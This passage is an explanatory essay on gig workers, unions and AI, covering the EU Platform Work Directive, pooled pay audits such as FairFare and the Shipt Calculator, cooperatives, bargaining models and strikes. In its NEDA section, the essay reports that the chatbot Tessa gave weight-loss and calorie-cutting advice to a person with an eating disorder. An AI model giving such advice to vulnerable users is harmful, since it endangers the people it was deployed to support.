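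The parties also agreed on a "digital clubhouse", an online space where cleaners can talk to each other and to their union. It is meant to do for people who work alone in customers' homes what a local union club does at many Danish workplaces. Because the space is part of the agreement, cleaners don't have to rely on someone starting a group chat. There seem to be no public figures on how many cleaners use it.

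Price-fixing rules are also a problem outside the United States. In 2020 Denmark's competition authority objected to Hilfr's minimum prices for cleaners who remained freelance, and Hilfr agreed to drop them. The European Commission has since issued guidelines that protect many collective agreements by self-employed people who work alone, including those who work through platforms.

### The EU's duty to provide a private channel

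The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, extends the idea to the whole EU, where about 43 million people work through platforms. The directive makes it easier for these workers to claim employee status, restricts automated management and gives their representatives a right to information and consultation.

Article 20 requires platforms to give workers, whether employees or self-employed, a way to contact each other privately and securely, and to contact their representatives or hear from them. A platform may use its own app or something similarly effective, but it must not read or monitor the messages.

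Article 20 sets no quality standards for the channel. A platform could make it hard to find, or offer one that is slow and full of spam. *Implementing Article 20 of the EU Platform Work Directive*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, argues that governments must require channels that are useful in practice. It describes four possible operators: a separate team inside the platform, an outside company, a union, or a non-profit set up for the purpose. An internal team might not satisfy the ban on monitoring, since it would still be part of the company. Several platforms told the researchers they were open to a union running the channel.

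Whoever runs an online forum for these workers must remove fraud and illegal content, and perhaps translate among the dozen languages that couriers speak. Language models could do much of this cheaply, but workers would have to trust the operator with every message the model processed. Unions would also have to agree on who may recruit there. The operator must also confirm who works for the platform without giving the company control over who joins, as Amazon had with Dynamo.

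Workers have good reason to want a channel their platform can't read. In 2020, a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced workers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

### Which countries met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Workers may still lack a working channel, even in the four countries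 that met the deadline.

Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch. Denmark has one of the best-known agreements on platform work but had no draft that would extend similar rights to other platforms. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany's upper house had urged the government to produce a bill before the deadline and suggested requiring delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Unions also fear that some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing protections, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

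*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on deadline day the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a whistleblower directive. But a courier generally can't enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company. Until Germany passes its law, a courier in Berlin who wants to reach colleagues will probably have to find their WhatsApp group.

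## Pooling workers' data and running worker cooperatives

Even in a group chat with hundreds of colleagues, drivers can compare only the jobs they have seen. The company sees every offer and refusal, what each passenger paid and what each driver received, so it knows its take rate, the share of the fare that it keeps. A driver who earns £15 from a trip can't tell whether the passenger paid £18 or £30. If her income falls, she can't tell whether the company changed its pay formula, signed up too many drivers or had a slow week.

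Uber has widened this gap in Britain. It used to pay by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare (its "take rate"), first 20 and later 25 percent. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It also stopped showing fares in drivers' weekly reports, and it bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes a driver who learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. British drivers now get a weekly average take rate, but no figure for each trip. Uber also stopped publishing its global take rate in 2025, according to *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025) by NELP, a US workers' rights group.

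### How workers audited Shipt's pay

Workers can narrow the information gap with their employers by pooling their records. Shipt, a US grocery delivery company that Target owns, used to pay $5 an order plus 7.5 percent of the customer's bill. In 2020 it gradually switched to a secret formula, which it said would match pay more closely to effort. Workers who suspected a pay cut sent organizers screenshots of their pay history, and the organizers typed every order into a spreadsheet.

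*Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the Shipt Calculator, a tool that replaced the typing. Workers texted their screenshots to a phone number, since many had no computer for using a website. A text-recognition program extracted the date, the customer's bill, the pay and the tip for each order. Workers could then text a command to compare their own pay under the two formulas. That gave them a reason to contribute even if they expected nothing from the campaign, much like the members-only benefits that Olson recommended to unions.

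Calacci and Pentland then removed bad data. The program sometimes dropped a digit and turned a $16 payment into $6, which would look like a pay cut. They kept only orders where the pay and tip added up to the recorded total. They also removed orders that paid more than $55 before tips, orders where the customer spent over $500, and workers who had sent fewer than ten orders. This reduced the sample from 5,684 orders by 201 workers to 5,271 orders by 140 workers.

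Because Shipt had published its old formula, the researchers could work out what each order would have paid under it. In one order the customer spent $187.55, so the old formula would have paid

5 + 0.075 × 187.55 = $19.07.

The worker got $14.00. This method is much better than comparing average pay before and after the switch, because customers may have ordered more in one month than in another. Its weak point is the customer's bill. If the program misread it, an order paid under the old formula would look like one paid under the new formula, and the check on pay and tips wouldn't catch the mistake.

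In this sample, the new formula paid the average worker 57 cents more per order, consistent with Shipt's statement that average pay was consistent or slightly higher. But about 41 percent of the workers lost money, and half of those who did lost at least 10 percent. The same people tended to lose week after week.

Those 140 of Shipt's roughly 200,000 workers volunteered through a campaign against the new formula, so the 41 percent can't be applied to the whole workforce. The audit is still strong evidence that the formula cut pay for nearly 60 people. Calacci and Pentland also estimated that 35 percent of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage. That estimate is less reliable because it leaves out tips and counts all the time between a worker's first and last delivery, including breaks and any work for other apps.

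The workers' group Coworker.org published early results in *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020). It also announced that workers would refuse orders for three days and were asking customers not to order. Two years later, Calacci and Pentland report no concession from Shipt. They add that no group of workers had used the tool without a researcher's help.

### FairFare and the Colorado law

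In 2023 a union of Colorado drivers failed to get a pay transparency law passed. Some of its organizers blamed the companies' lobbyists, who could cite internal data that the union could not check. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe the tool they built with the union to prepare for the next attempt.

The researchers first suggested putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report their fare. Drivers rejected this because a passenger's complaint could get them deactivated (locked out of the app). Instead, drivers connected their Uber accounts through Argyle, a service that provides workers' income records. These records turned out to include the price the passenger paid. The researchers checked Argyle's figures by giving each other rides.

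Forty-five drivers contributed data on 76,625 rides. Uber's average take rate, the share of the fare it keeps, was 30 percent. Drivers had guessed 55 percent and thought 21 percent would be fair. The rate peaked at about 44 percent around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24 percent in 2024.

These results were awkward for the union because Uber was taking much less than union members believed. Calacci and colleagues write that averages were often less useful for lobbying than extreme cases, such as rides where Uber took 80 percent or more. Those rides are a fair reason to show drivers the price of every trip, but they don't show that Uber usually takes most of the fare. If a union quotes only the worst rides, the company can easily reply with the average.

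Colorado passed the law in 2024. Since February 2025, companies have had to show drivers after each trip what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The law sets no minimum pay and no limit on the take rate. It is hard to tell how much FairFare contributed, because the evidence is an interview with two of the union's organizers, who thought the data had helped them negotiate the bill. One of the researchers also worked part-time for the union.

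Drivers elsewhere kept joining FairFare. *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* (Schwarz, 2025) reports that by December 2025 it held data on four million rides from more than 1,000 accounts. Pooling is still useful in Colorado because, under the law there, each driver sees only their own trips.

Pay records can also help individual drivers. Seattle lets wrongly deactivated drivers claim compensation if they can show their earnings for the previous 12 weeks. If a driver earned $9,600 in those weeks and then lost three weeks' work, the records would support a claim for about $2,400. *FareShare* (2025) describes a tool that a drivers' union has used since December 2024 to estimate such losses. These claims don't require a representative sample, so they avoid the biggest weakness of volunteer data.

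### What British drivers got by asking for their data

British and EU law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, made such requests for 258 Uber drivers, and Binns and colleagues analysed their 1.5 million trips. Drivers typically received 40 to 45 files each. The files had no trip number to connect a fare to a payment, so the researchers had to match them by time.

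Of 114 Uber drivers followed from a year before dynamic pricing to a year after it, 93 earned less per hour afterwards, and the group's average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Uber's mean take rate stayed at 25 percent, as the company had said, but the median rose to 29 percent, and Uber took a larger share of the fare on more expensive trips.

Dynamic pricing may not have caused the whole fall in pay. Drivers said that Uber had recently signed up many new drivers, which would leave everyone waiting longer between trips. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from that of dynamic pricing. The Shipt audit was far smaller, but it could isolate the formula's effect because it calculated both payments for the same order.

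The researchers also trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it, such as its length and the time of day. A model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well. One trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average, but one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. Experienced drivers' knowledge of which trips paid well probably became much less useful in 2023. Pooled data could help them learn the new pay patterns faster.

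In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange took Uber to court in Amsterdam over the pay of about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*. The claim alleges that Uber uses drivers' data to set a personal rate for each ride. Uber denies adjusting offers based on an individual driver's behaviour. The audit doesn't settle the dispute, because a proper test would need to compare offers that Uber made to different drivers for the same trip at the same time.

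Companies sometimes resist handing over data. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that trade secrets don't justify withholding information that explains an algorithm's decisions. That October a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### Why estimates of Uber's share differ

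Published take rates vary widely enough that a union could choose one to suit its argument. The advocacy outlet More Perfect Union reported early FairFare data in which the most common rate was 46 percent, or 53 percent when demand was high. In the later, larger sample, those figures were about 27 and 39 percent. Consumer Reports found that Uber and Lyft kept between 43 and 49.5 percent on average. It had volunteers in Portland, Oregon, ride with drivers from a local union, then compared the riders' and drivers' receipts.

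The studies cover different cities and years, but the researchers' choices matter too. FairFare leaves out trips on which Uber lost money, usually because the passenger had a discount. With three invented trips, the effect looks like this:

| Trip | Passenger pays | Driver gets | Company keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | $20 | $12 | $8 |
| Ordinary | $20 | $16 | $4 |
| Discounted | $10 | $12 | −$2 |

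Across all three trips the company keeps $10 out of $50, or 20 percent. Without the discounted trip, it keeps $12 out of $40, or 30 percent. Both figures are correct, but they cover different sets of trips, so an audit should publish its rules for removing data along with the result.

The take rate may not be the best number to bargain over, because a lower take rate on fewer trips could leave a driver worse off. Gig workers interviewed for *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (2024) asked for data on hourly pay and average pay by type of ride. Policy experts wanted to know how many hours and jobs it takes to earn a living.

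Until recently, US ride-hail drivers could use such figures to lobby or protest, but had no certified union that could use them in bargaining. In May 2026, drivers in Massachusetts became the first in the country to certify one, according to Willingham (2026). Such a union could try to negotiate regular access to the pay data for all its drivers, so it wouldn't have to rely on volunteers.

### Turkopticon

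Workers can also pool their opinions of employers, which requires no company data. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients could reject a finished task, keep the work and pay nothing. Amazon's system rated workers but gave them no way to rate clients. In 2008 two researchers, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, launched Turkopticon, a browser add-on that let workers review clients and showed the reviews alongside the available tasks. Irani later worked on Dynamo, the campaigning website for the same workers.

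A bad review of a client helps a worker immediately, since she can skip that client's tasks. It puts pressure on the client only if enough good workers skip them too. Beginners who need to build up a record may take the work anyway, and reviews don't change the rule that lets clients refuse to pay. A few angry workers can also give a misleading picture of a client, and that distortion is harder to detect than a misread screenshot.

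### Assistants that work for the worker

Audits and reviews examine past work, but drivers often have only seconds to accept an offer. In *A Bottom-Up End-User Intelligent Assistant Approach to Empower Gig Workers*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2022) propose giving every driver an AI assistant that would read each offer from the phone's screen, share the details with other drivers' assistants and predict demand. It would then recommend accepting or declining the offer, based on what the driver wanted. One driver they met had to stay close to home because she was caring for someone, a need the company's software ignored.

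The same network could coordinate refusals. If trips from one area were systematically underpaid, all the assistants could recommend declining them until the pay rose. This might help a campaign like #DeclineNow, though drivers could still switch off the assistant and take the trips everyone else was refusing.

When Li and colleagues published the proposal, they had built only the part that reads the screen, an Android program called Crepe. Other parts existed separately. Apps such as Mystro and Maxymo already helped individual drivers filter trips or calculate their rates, and FairFare now pools pay data. Without any software assistants, the Seattle group Working Washington got Postmates delivery workers to refuse jobs that had no bonus pay, in a campaign called Blitz Up. Current language models also read screenshots far better than the software of 2020 did, so the technology is probably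 no longer the main obstacle.

The drivers are also competing with each other. If the assistants send 20 drivers to the airport because it pays best, but only eight passengers are waiting there, 12 drivers waste the trip. The software would have to send some of them elsewhere, and drivers would have to trust it to share out the good trips fairly. Li and colleagues warn that passengers in neighbourhoods that drivers consider undesirable might wait longer, pay more or get no ride. Companies could also ban software that reads their apps.

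### Selling data or owning the business

In a data cooperative, workers jointly own and manage their data. US gig drivers formed one called Driver's Seat, whose members contributed their work records and got an app that helped them see which hours and platforms paid best. The cooperative sold data to outside buyers, aiming to pay members a share. Li and colleagues judged that it offered only limited AI support for planning work.

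Calacci and Pentland note that a cooperative that owes its members dividends needs to make a profit from their data. That profit may be small, and most drivers would probably gain more by using their data as evidence in bargaining than by selling it. If, hypothetically, a city paid $50,000 for traffic data from 2,000 drivers, each would get $25 before costs. If the same data helped them win a 4 percent raise, a driver who earned $30,000 would gain $1,200 a year.

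In a worker cooperative, the workers own the business, usually with one vote each, and decide what to do with any profit. The Drivers Cooperative, which launched in New York in 2021, applied this model to ride-hailing. Like Uber, it needed software to match drivers with passengers, but its drivers could vote on the rules the software applied to them. Stocksy, a cooperative of photographers, sells their pictures online. If an AI company wanted to train an image generator on those pictures, the photographers could decide whether to agree and how to divide the fee.

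Ownership can also change who gains when AI reduces the amount of work. Suppose ten translators earn $50,000 a year each, and software that costs $20,000 a year cuts the time their work takes by a fifth. Outside owners could dismiss two translators and save $80,000 a year after paying for the software. If the translators owned the firm, all ten could work a four-day week and give up $2,000 each a year to pay for the software.

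The translators could lose that gain if rival firms dismiss staff and use the savings to cut prices, because the cooperative might then have to charge its clients $80,000 less too. Each translator would earn $40,000 for a four-day week, the same hourly rate as before, and most of the benefit would go to the clients.

Buying the machines is harder still for workers who earn little. Uber plans to introduce driverless cars in several European cities. A cooperative that owned such cars could keep paying its members after they stopped driving. But if 1,000 drivers each put in $5,000 and a car cost $100,000, they could buy only 50 cars, or one for every 20 members. A bank might lend them more, but it would first want evidence that the cooperative had customers. Stocksy had an easier start than most cooperatives because one of its founders, Bruce Livingstone, had earlier sold the photo company iStockphoto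 for $50 million.

Li and colleagues list other obstacles to cooperatives in physical gig work, including the costs of following regulations, checking workers' backgrounds and controlling quality. Ride-hailing also favours whichever company has the most cars. If idle cars are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one is proportional to

1 / √(number of idle cars).

If a company has 900 idle cars and a cooperative has 100, the company's nearest car can therefore be a third as far from a passenger as the cooperative's. If the company's car arrives in three minutes, the cooperative's takes about nine. If the cooperative kept 15 percent of a $20 fare instead of 30 percent, it would have $3 to divide between the driver and the passenger, but many passengers wouldn't wait six more minutes for a share of that. The cooperative has a better chance of competing for rides that a hospital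 books for patients a day ahead, because nobody is waiting for the nearest car.

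## Strikes and leverage when AI can do part of the work

Most workers' strongest threat against their employer is to stop working. A strike hurts the employer less if AI can keep part of the business running, as in the warehouse example, and the union will then probably have to settle for a smaller raise.

### How each side's fallback affects pay

Economists often analyse wage talks with a formula developed from a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash. In a made-up example, a worker produces $100 an hour for her employer (R). During a dispute, she receives $30 an hour from strike pay and odd jobs (u), and the employer earns F an hour without her.

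If the two sides agree on a wage w, she gains w − u compared with the dispute, and the employer gains R − w − F. Adding the two gains cancels out the wage:

(w − u) + (R − w − F) = R − F − u.

This total is the surplus, or what the two sides together lose by failing to agree. If workers take a share β of it on top of their fallback, the wage is

w = u + β(R − F − u).

Nash proposed the wage that makes the product of the two gains, (w − u) × (R − w − F), as large as possible. That happens when the gains are equal, so β is 0.5. Later versions let β vary, because a more patient or better-organized side may take more. With β at 0.5, the wage depends on F like this:

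| Employer's fallback (F) | Surplus | Wage | Employer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $70 | $65 | $35 |
| $40 | $30 | $45 | $55 |
| $60 | $10 | $35 | $65 |
| $70 | $0 | Nothing to bargain over | $70 |

At $70, the employer does as well without her as it does paying her the $30 she could get elsewhere. Above $70, it would rather do without her permanently.

A union can't overcome this just by bargaining harder. If F is $60, even a union that took the entire surplus would get a wage of only $40, compared with the $65 that an evenly matched union gets when F is zero. Raising the workers' fallback helps a little. With F at $40, a bigger strike fund that lifts u from $30 to $40 raises the wage from $45 to $50.

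AI can also make the worker more productive. If she produces $140 an hour with AI, and AI also lets the employer earn $40 an hour without her, her wage stays at $65. In this formula, AI lowers her pay only if it adds more to what the employer can earn without her than to what the employer earns with her.

The formula assumes that both sides know all these numbers. If they did, they would never need to strike. In practice, AI makes F hard to estimate. A union that believes F is $20 expects a wage of $55, while an employer that believes F is $50 expects to pay $40. A strike would test these estimates, at considerable expense to both sides.

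### What the employer can earn without the strikers

Suppose AI can do 60 percent of the work, customers will pay 80 percent of the usual price for the result, and the software costs $8 an hour. The employer's fallback is then

0.6 × 0.8 × $100 − $8 = $40.

If mistakes annoy customers so much that they will pay only half price, F falls to $22 and the wage rises from $45 to $54.

This calculation assumes that the employer can sell 60 percent of the work without the other 40 percent, which often isn't true. If AI prepares every prescription in a pharmacy but the law requires a pharmacist to approve them, the pharmacy can't sell any while its pharmacists are on strike. Licensing can therefore keep F close to zero even if AI does most of the work well.

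An employer may also need the strikers to check the AI's output. *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that Reuters makes its journalists verify anything AI generates, and that the BBC publishes no AI-assisted story until a journalist has approved it. It calls the time this takes a "verification tax". During a strike, only managers are left to do the checking, so AI could probably do less work than it does on a normal day.

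Stockpiles matter most at the start of a strike. A studio with three months of finished episodes loses little in the first week, while a daily newspaper has to publish the next day. An employer that already uses AI can expand its use right away, but one that has never used it may need longer to set it up than most strikes last. A union that accepts AI in the workplace between strikes may therefore make it easier for the employer to keep operating during the next one.

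### Automation as a threat

An employer can gain from AI in wage talks without installing it. *Robots or Workers* (2020), by the economists Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models an employer with a vacancy who can either hire someone or pay a fixed cost to automate the job. In the model, the option to automate gives the employer a better alternative if wage talks fail, so job seekers have to accept lower wages.

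The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, fell in the United States from about 63 percent in 2000 to 56 percent in 2018. *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), an FRBSF Economic Letter by Leduc and Liu, estimates that it would have fallen only to about 59.5 percent if automation had stayed at its long-run average. On that estimate, automation would account for roughly half the decline. The threat of automation is strongest in booms, when automating a job is most profitable and workers would normally expect a raise. It doesn't reduce total employment in the model, because employers create more jobs when they know they can automate the ones they fail to fill.

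Leduc and Liu's estimate is indirect because they inferred the role of automation from unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity, without counting robots. In their model, workers bargain individually, without a union. The later journal article, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024), uses the same mechanism to explain why unemployment swings so much more than wages do. Jacobo (2023), in *There Is Power in General Equilibrium*, fits a different model to the whole post-war period. He concludes that the rise and fall of workers' power was probably the most important factor in the labour share, profits and unemployment, though automation was also a key factor in the labour share.

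Two studies of the threat itself have conflicting findings about unions. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) combined US survey data with an index of how easily employers could automate each occupation. It found that the threat lowered wages even where employers hadn't adopted the technology, and lowered them more where unions were stronger. The formula predicts this pattern. When F rises by $10, workers who take half of the surplus lose $5 an hour, while workers who take only a fifth lose $2, because they had won less to begin with.

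*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) compared German manufacturing workers' pay with the extra revenue their work brought in between 1997 and 2018. At the average plant, workers received 79 cents of each additional euro. In East Germany, exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in areas where unions were weaker. One possible explanation is that a strong union has more to lose from automation but can also restrict how the employer uses it, which would keep F down. The studies also measure different things, so they don't settle whether a union protects its members from the threat.

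Byambasuren also cites others' research on whether such threats make people want a union. In the US, workers who fear losing their jobs to automation are more likely to say they would join one. In Denmark, the threat of employers moving work abroad reduced union membership.

All of this evidence predates modern language models, and no published study seems to have measured their effect on union-negotiated pay. A recent model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) predicts that the pay of workers whom AI can fully replace will follow the price of AI. The bargaining formula sets a similar limit. If AI can do the whole $100 job for $50, F is $50, and the employer will not pay a person more than that. If the price falls to $30, there is nothing left to bargain over. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi who reported tougher competition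 for online work, but they set their prices individually, so the survey provides little evidence about bargaining.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that if a union still had enough leverage to make an employer pay for each job the employer automated, this would reduce excessive automation but not end it. Their model concerns the money that laid-off workers no longer spend.

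In a simple example, seven identical firms sell to the same customers. A task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves a firm $70. The displaced worker replaces $30 of the lost $100 with other income, leaving a loss of $70. Workers spend half their income on the seven firms' products, so the firms together lose $35 in sales for each automated task. But the firm that automates the task bears only a seventh of that loss, or $5.

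Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Suppose the first costs almost nothing to hand over to AI, and the cost rises by $1 for each additional percent of the firm's tasks. Each firm keeps going until that cost reaches $65, so it automates 65 percent of its tasks. If the seven owners decided together, they would count the full $35 loss and stop at 35 percent, and all of them would make more money. The general formula for the gap is

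ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k,

where ℓ is the sales lost per automated task ($35), N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate (here, $100 over the whole range). The gap in this example is 30 percentage points.

Suppose each firm's workers win $20 in severance for every automated task. Automating a task then saves the firm only $50, and the laid-off workers spend half of their severance on the firms' products, which cuts the lost sales to $25. Each firm now automates about 46 percent of its tasks. The owners together would prefer 25 percent, so the gap has shrunk from 30 points to about 21. Closing it would take $70 in severance, enough to replace all the lost income. In this example, that would also use up the firm's entire saving, so it wouldn't automate at all.

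The rest of the gap remains because most of the lost sales hurt the other six firms. Their owners aren't party to the talks, and neither are their workers, who still have their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation can fully correct this. In the example, a tax of $30 per task would bring each firm down to 35 percent.

This result is theoretical and depends on laid-off workers losing income. If they soon found better-paid jobs, firms in the model would automate too little. Bargaining still helps in the model, since severance reduced automation from 65 to 46 percent and gave displaced workers some money. A union that bargained with all seven firms at once, as some do in continental Europe, might achieve more. With members in every firm, it could check whether each was keeping a promise to automate less, which rival firms can't easily do.

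### The helpline that switched to a chatbot

In March 2023, staff at the helpline of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, won a union election. Four days after the result became official, NEDA told them it was closing the helpline and they would lose their jobs in June. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, the charity's chair told them on a call that it expected a "transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology" around 1 June. WHYY reports that the helpline had five staff, while a worker quoted in Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* says four. The staff worked with at least 90 volunteers, and nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year.

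NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with its decision. It said that the pandemic had more than doubled the number of people contacting the helpline, many of them suicidal, and that volunteers without crisis training couldn't handle those cases. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46 percent of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply. These were serious problems, but they don't explain why the announcement came four days after the union was certified.

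Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot Tessa for help and received weight-loss tips, including advice to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Tessa's designers had given it only prewritten answers, but the company that ran it had added a feature that could generate new ones. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change. On 7 June, NEDA's chief executive said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa had been separate decisions.

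The workers never got a ruling on whether the layoffs were retaliation. The NLRB's *NEDA* docket (2023) shows a charge against the employer dated 3 April, and a second docket shows another dated 8 May. The agency approved the withdrawal of both on 31 May, the day after Tessa went offline.

NEDA gave its service away, so when it replaced its staff with a bad chatbot, complaints from the people who suffered could embarrass the charity but didn't directly reduce its income. A business that did the same would lose sales. AI may weaken workers' leverage most where the people who depend on their work have little power over the employer.

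### Using AI during a strike

In March 2024, during the Boston University graduate workers' strike, the dean of arts and sciences emailed faculty a list of ways to keep classes going. One was to use generative AI to give feedback on assignments or lead discussions of readings. After an outcry, the university said it neither planned to replace its teaching assistants with AI nor believed it could. The strike lasted about seven months and ended with a contract. There seem to be no figures on how many instructors followed the suggestion, so the email is evidence that an administrator considered AI a possible stopgap, but not that AI worked as one.

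Journalists at the Guardian have better evidence that their employer used AI. Nearly 500 of them went on strike in December 2024 over the sale of the Guardian's sister paper, the Observer. London Freelance Branch's *Reform needed at the Guardian* reports that a union representative later said management had used an AI tool called Headline Helper to help put out a skeleton website and newspaper. He said this broke an agreement to consult staff before introducing AI. The labour lawyers Vogt and Subasinghe report that strikers had noticed "weird" headlines. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi note that management disputes the details.

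Writing headlines is a small part of producing a newspaper, but having AI do it can save a lot of time for the few editors still at work. The use of AI probably didn't decide the outcome of the strike. The owners signed the sale at the end of the second day of the strike, and the journalists struck for two more days. Their negotiators later won some concessions, including redundancy terms for staff who didn't want to move to the new owner.

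When technology staff at the New York Times went on strike a few weeks earlier, the head of the AI company Perplexity publicly offered the publisher his services. He later said he had meant technical support on a busy day, not replacements for journalists or engineers. Vogt and Subasinghe point out that technical support was the strikers' job.

People still do most of the strike-breaking. Common Dreams' *'AI Will Not Scab Us'* reports that during a long strike at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, staff objected to the paper's use of AI, but its owner had also hired more than two dozen replacement workers. There seems to be no public record of how much of the strikers' work AI did in any strike in 2025 or 2026. The more recent disputes are better evidence about strikes over AI than about its use to break strikes.

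TikTok planned to replace about 150 staff in Berlin, mainly content moderators, with AI. The union ver.di held strikes in July 2025 (Euronews, 2025) and a four-day strike in September. The workers wanted three years' pay as severance and longer notice (Lomax, 2025, *Germany's TikTok moderators laid off for AI demand compensation*). After the July strikes, TikTok ended a union representative's contract, which the European Federation of Journalists called retaliation. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025) reports that the union accused management of blocking talks on severance and notice. No public account seems to describe a settlement.

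TikTok had apparently decided it could do without these moderators permanently. They could threaten to disrupt the changeover, but they would have little leverage once it was complete. The union argued that moderators understand political and cultural contexts that AI would miss, leaving the platform open to manipulation. Even if so, much of the harm would fall on users and the public, so it would cost TikTok little unless users left or regulators imposed fines.

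New York nurses did much better in early 2026, reaching a tentative deal with a 12 percent raise and AI safeguards after a strike of about a month, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune. Hospitals can hire temporary nurses during a strike, but they can't leave software to care for patients on a ward. Staff at ProPublica, the investigative news organization, went on strike in April 2026 over AI, layoffs and pay. Poynter reports that their union also filed a charge with the Labor Board because it had no chance to bargain over the company's AI policy. A spokesperson said the company wouldn't "make promises we can't responsibly keep".

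### The 2023 writers' strike

Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and stayed out for 148 days. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, they wanted to limit AI to research and help with script ideas, and to stop studios from training it on their work. Actors, who joined them in July, feared that studios would copy their faces and voices without consent or fair pay.

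During the 2023 writers' strike, studios couldn't have replaced a room of writers with the AI then available. They could hold out for months mainly because they had finished films and series to release. The writers used their leverage to restrict a technology that might have taken away much of it by a later strike. *Negotiating Technological Change* (Salamon, 2024) describes the resulting contract as providing protections over the use of AI. The contract left open whether studios may train models on writers' work, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A union that waits until AI can draft a usable script will find it harder to win similar limits, because its strike will cost the studios less.

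### Whether employers may automate strikers' jobs

Under a 1938 Supreme Court decision involving Mackay Radio, US employers may permanently replace workers who strike over pay and conditions. If the workers are striking over an unfair labour practice, the employer can hire only temporary replacements. Gantt explains in *Automation as Retaliation* that the law is unclear when an employer permanently gives a striker's job to a machine.

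An employer needs a "legitimate and substantial" business reason for refusing to take strikers back. Some courts have accepted as a reason that the job no longer made economic sense. But another court ruled against an employer that had secretly hired permanent replacements, because the secrecy suggested that the employer wanted to break the union. Gantt proposes that the Labor Board presume that automation begun during a strike is retaliation. An employer could rebut that presumption by showing, for example, that it had already automated much of the work before the strike, or that the technology had improved during the strike.

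The second exception could become large, because AI improves so quickly that an employer could often point to a better model released during a strike of several months. Gantt's proposal also covers only permanent automation. Under his reading of the law, an employer that used AI just to get through the strike would have nothing to justify, because it would not have refused to rehire anyone.

Vogt and Subasinghe look to international law instead. A committee of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, treats hiring replacements for strikers as a serious violation of workers' rights, except in essential services or an acute national crisis. Vogt and Subasinghe argue that the same should apply to replacing strikers with AI, because the rule is meant to stop employers from carrying on as if there were no strike. The committee hasn't yet considered such a case, and its decisions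 wouldn't override US law.

### Who keeps their leverage

Workers at a bottleneck can gain leverage even as AI takes over most of the work around them. Suppose 100 people process insurance claims, and AI can now do everything except approve the unusual ones, which still takes ten people. If the company can't close its books without those approvals, a strike by those ten can stop work that once took a strike by all 100 to stop. The other 90 have lost their leverage, though, and perhaps their jobs. The union can protect them only if the ten are willing to strike for their colleagues too. Gantt recounts that dockworkers' unions did something similar in the 1960s, securing an agreement that gave their members job security as ports mechanized.

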